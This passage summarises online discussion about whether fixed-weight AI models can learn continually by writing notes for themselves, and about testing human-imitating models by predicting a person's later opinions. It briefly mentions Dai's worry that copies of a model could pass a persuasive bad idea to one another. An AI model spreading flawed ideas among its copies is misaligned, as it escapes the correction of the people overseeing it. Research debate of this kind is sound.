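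In the comments on a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), one participant answered that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, try several versions and notice when it hadn't understood one. Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights has to make sense of the notes from scratch each time, in a limited number of steps. Another participant found this convincing, while the first still expected note-taking to work, though slowly and messily. The disagreement is mostly about capability. If notes do work, Dai's worry about copies passing on a persuasive bad idea applies to them too.

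A designer could at least test an imitator on changes that have already happened, by training it on what somebody wrote up to the age of 30 and comparing the opinions it predicts for them at 40 with their real ones. Success would be a good reason to trust its predictions ten years ahead, but a much weaker reason to trust them a thousand years ahead. In a related discussion, a supporter of imitating people conceded that the right answer for a thousand years isn't even clear, since nobody has lived that long.
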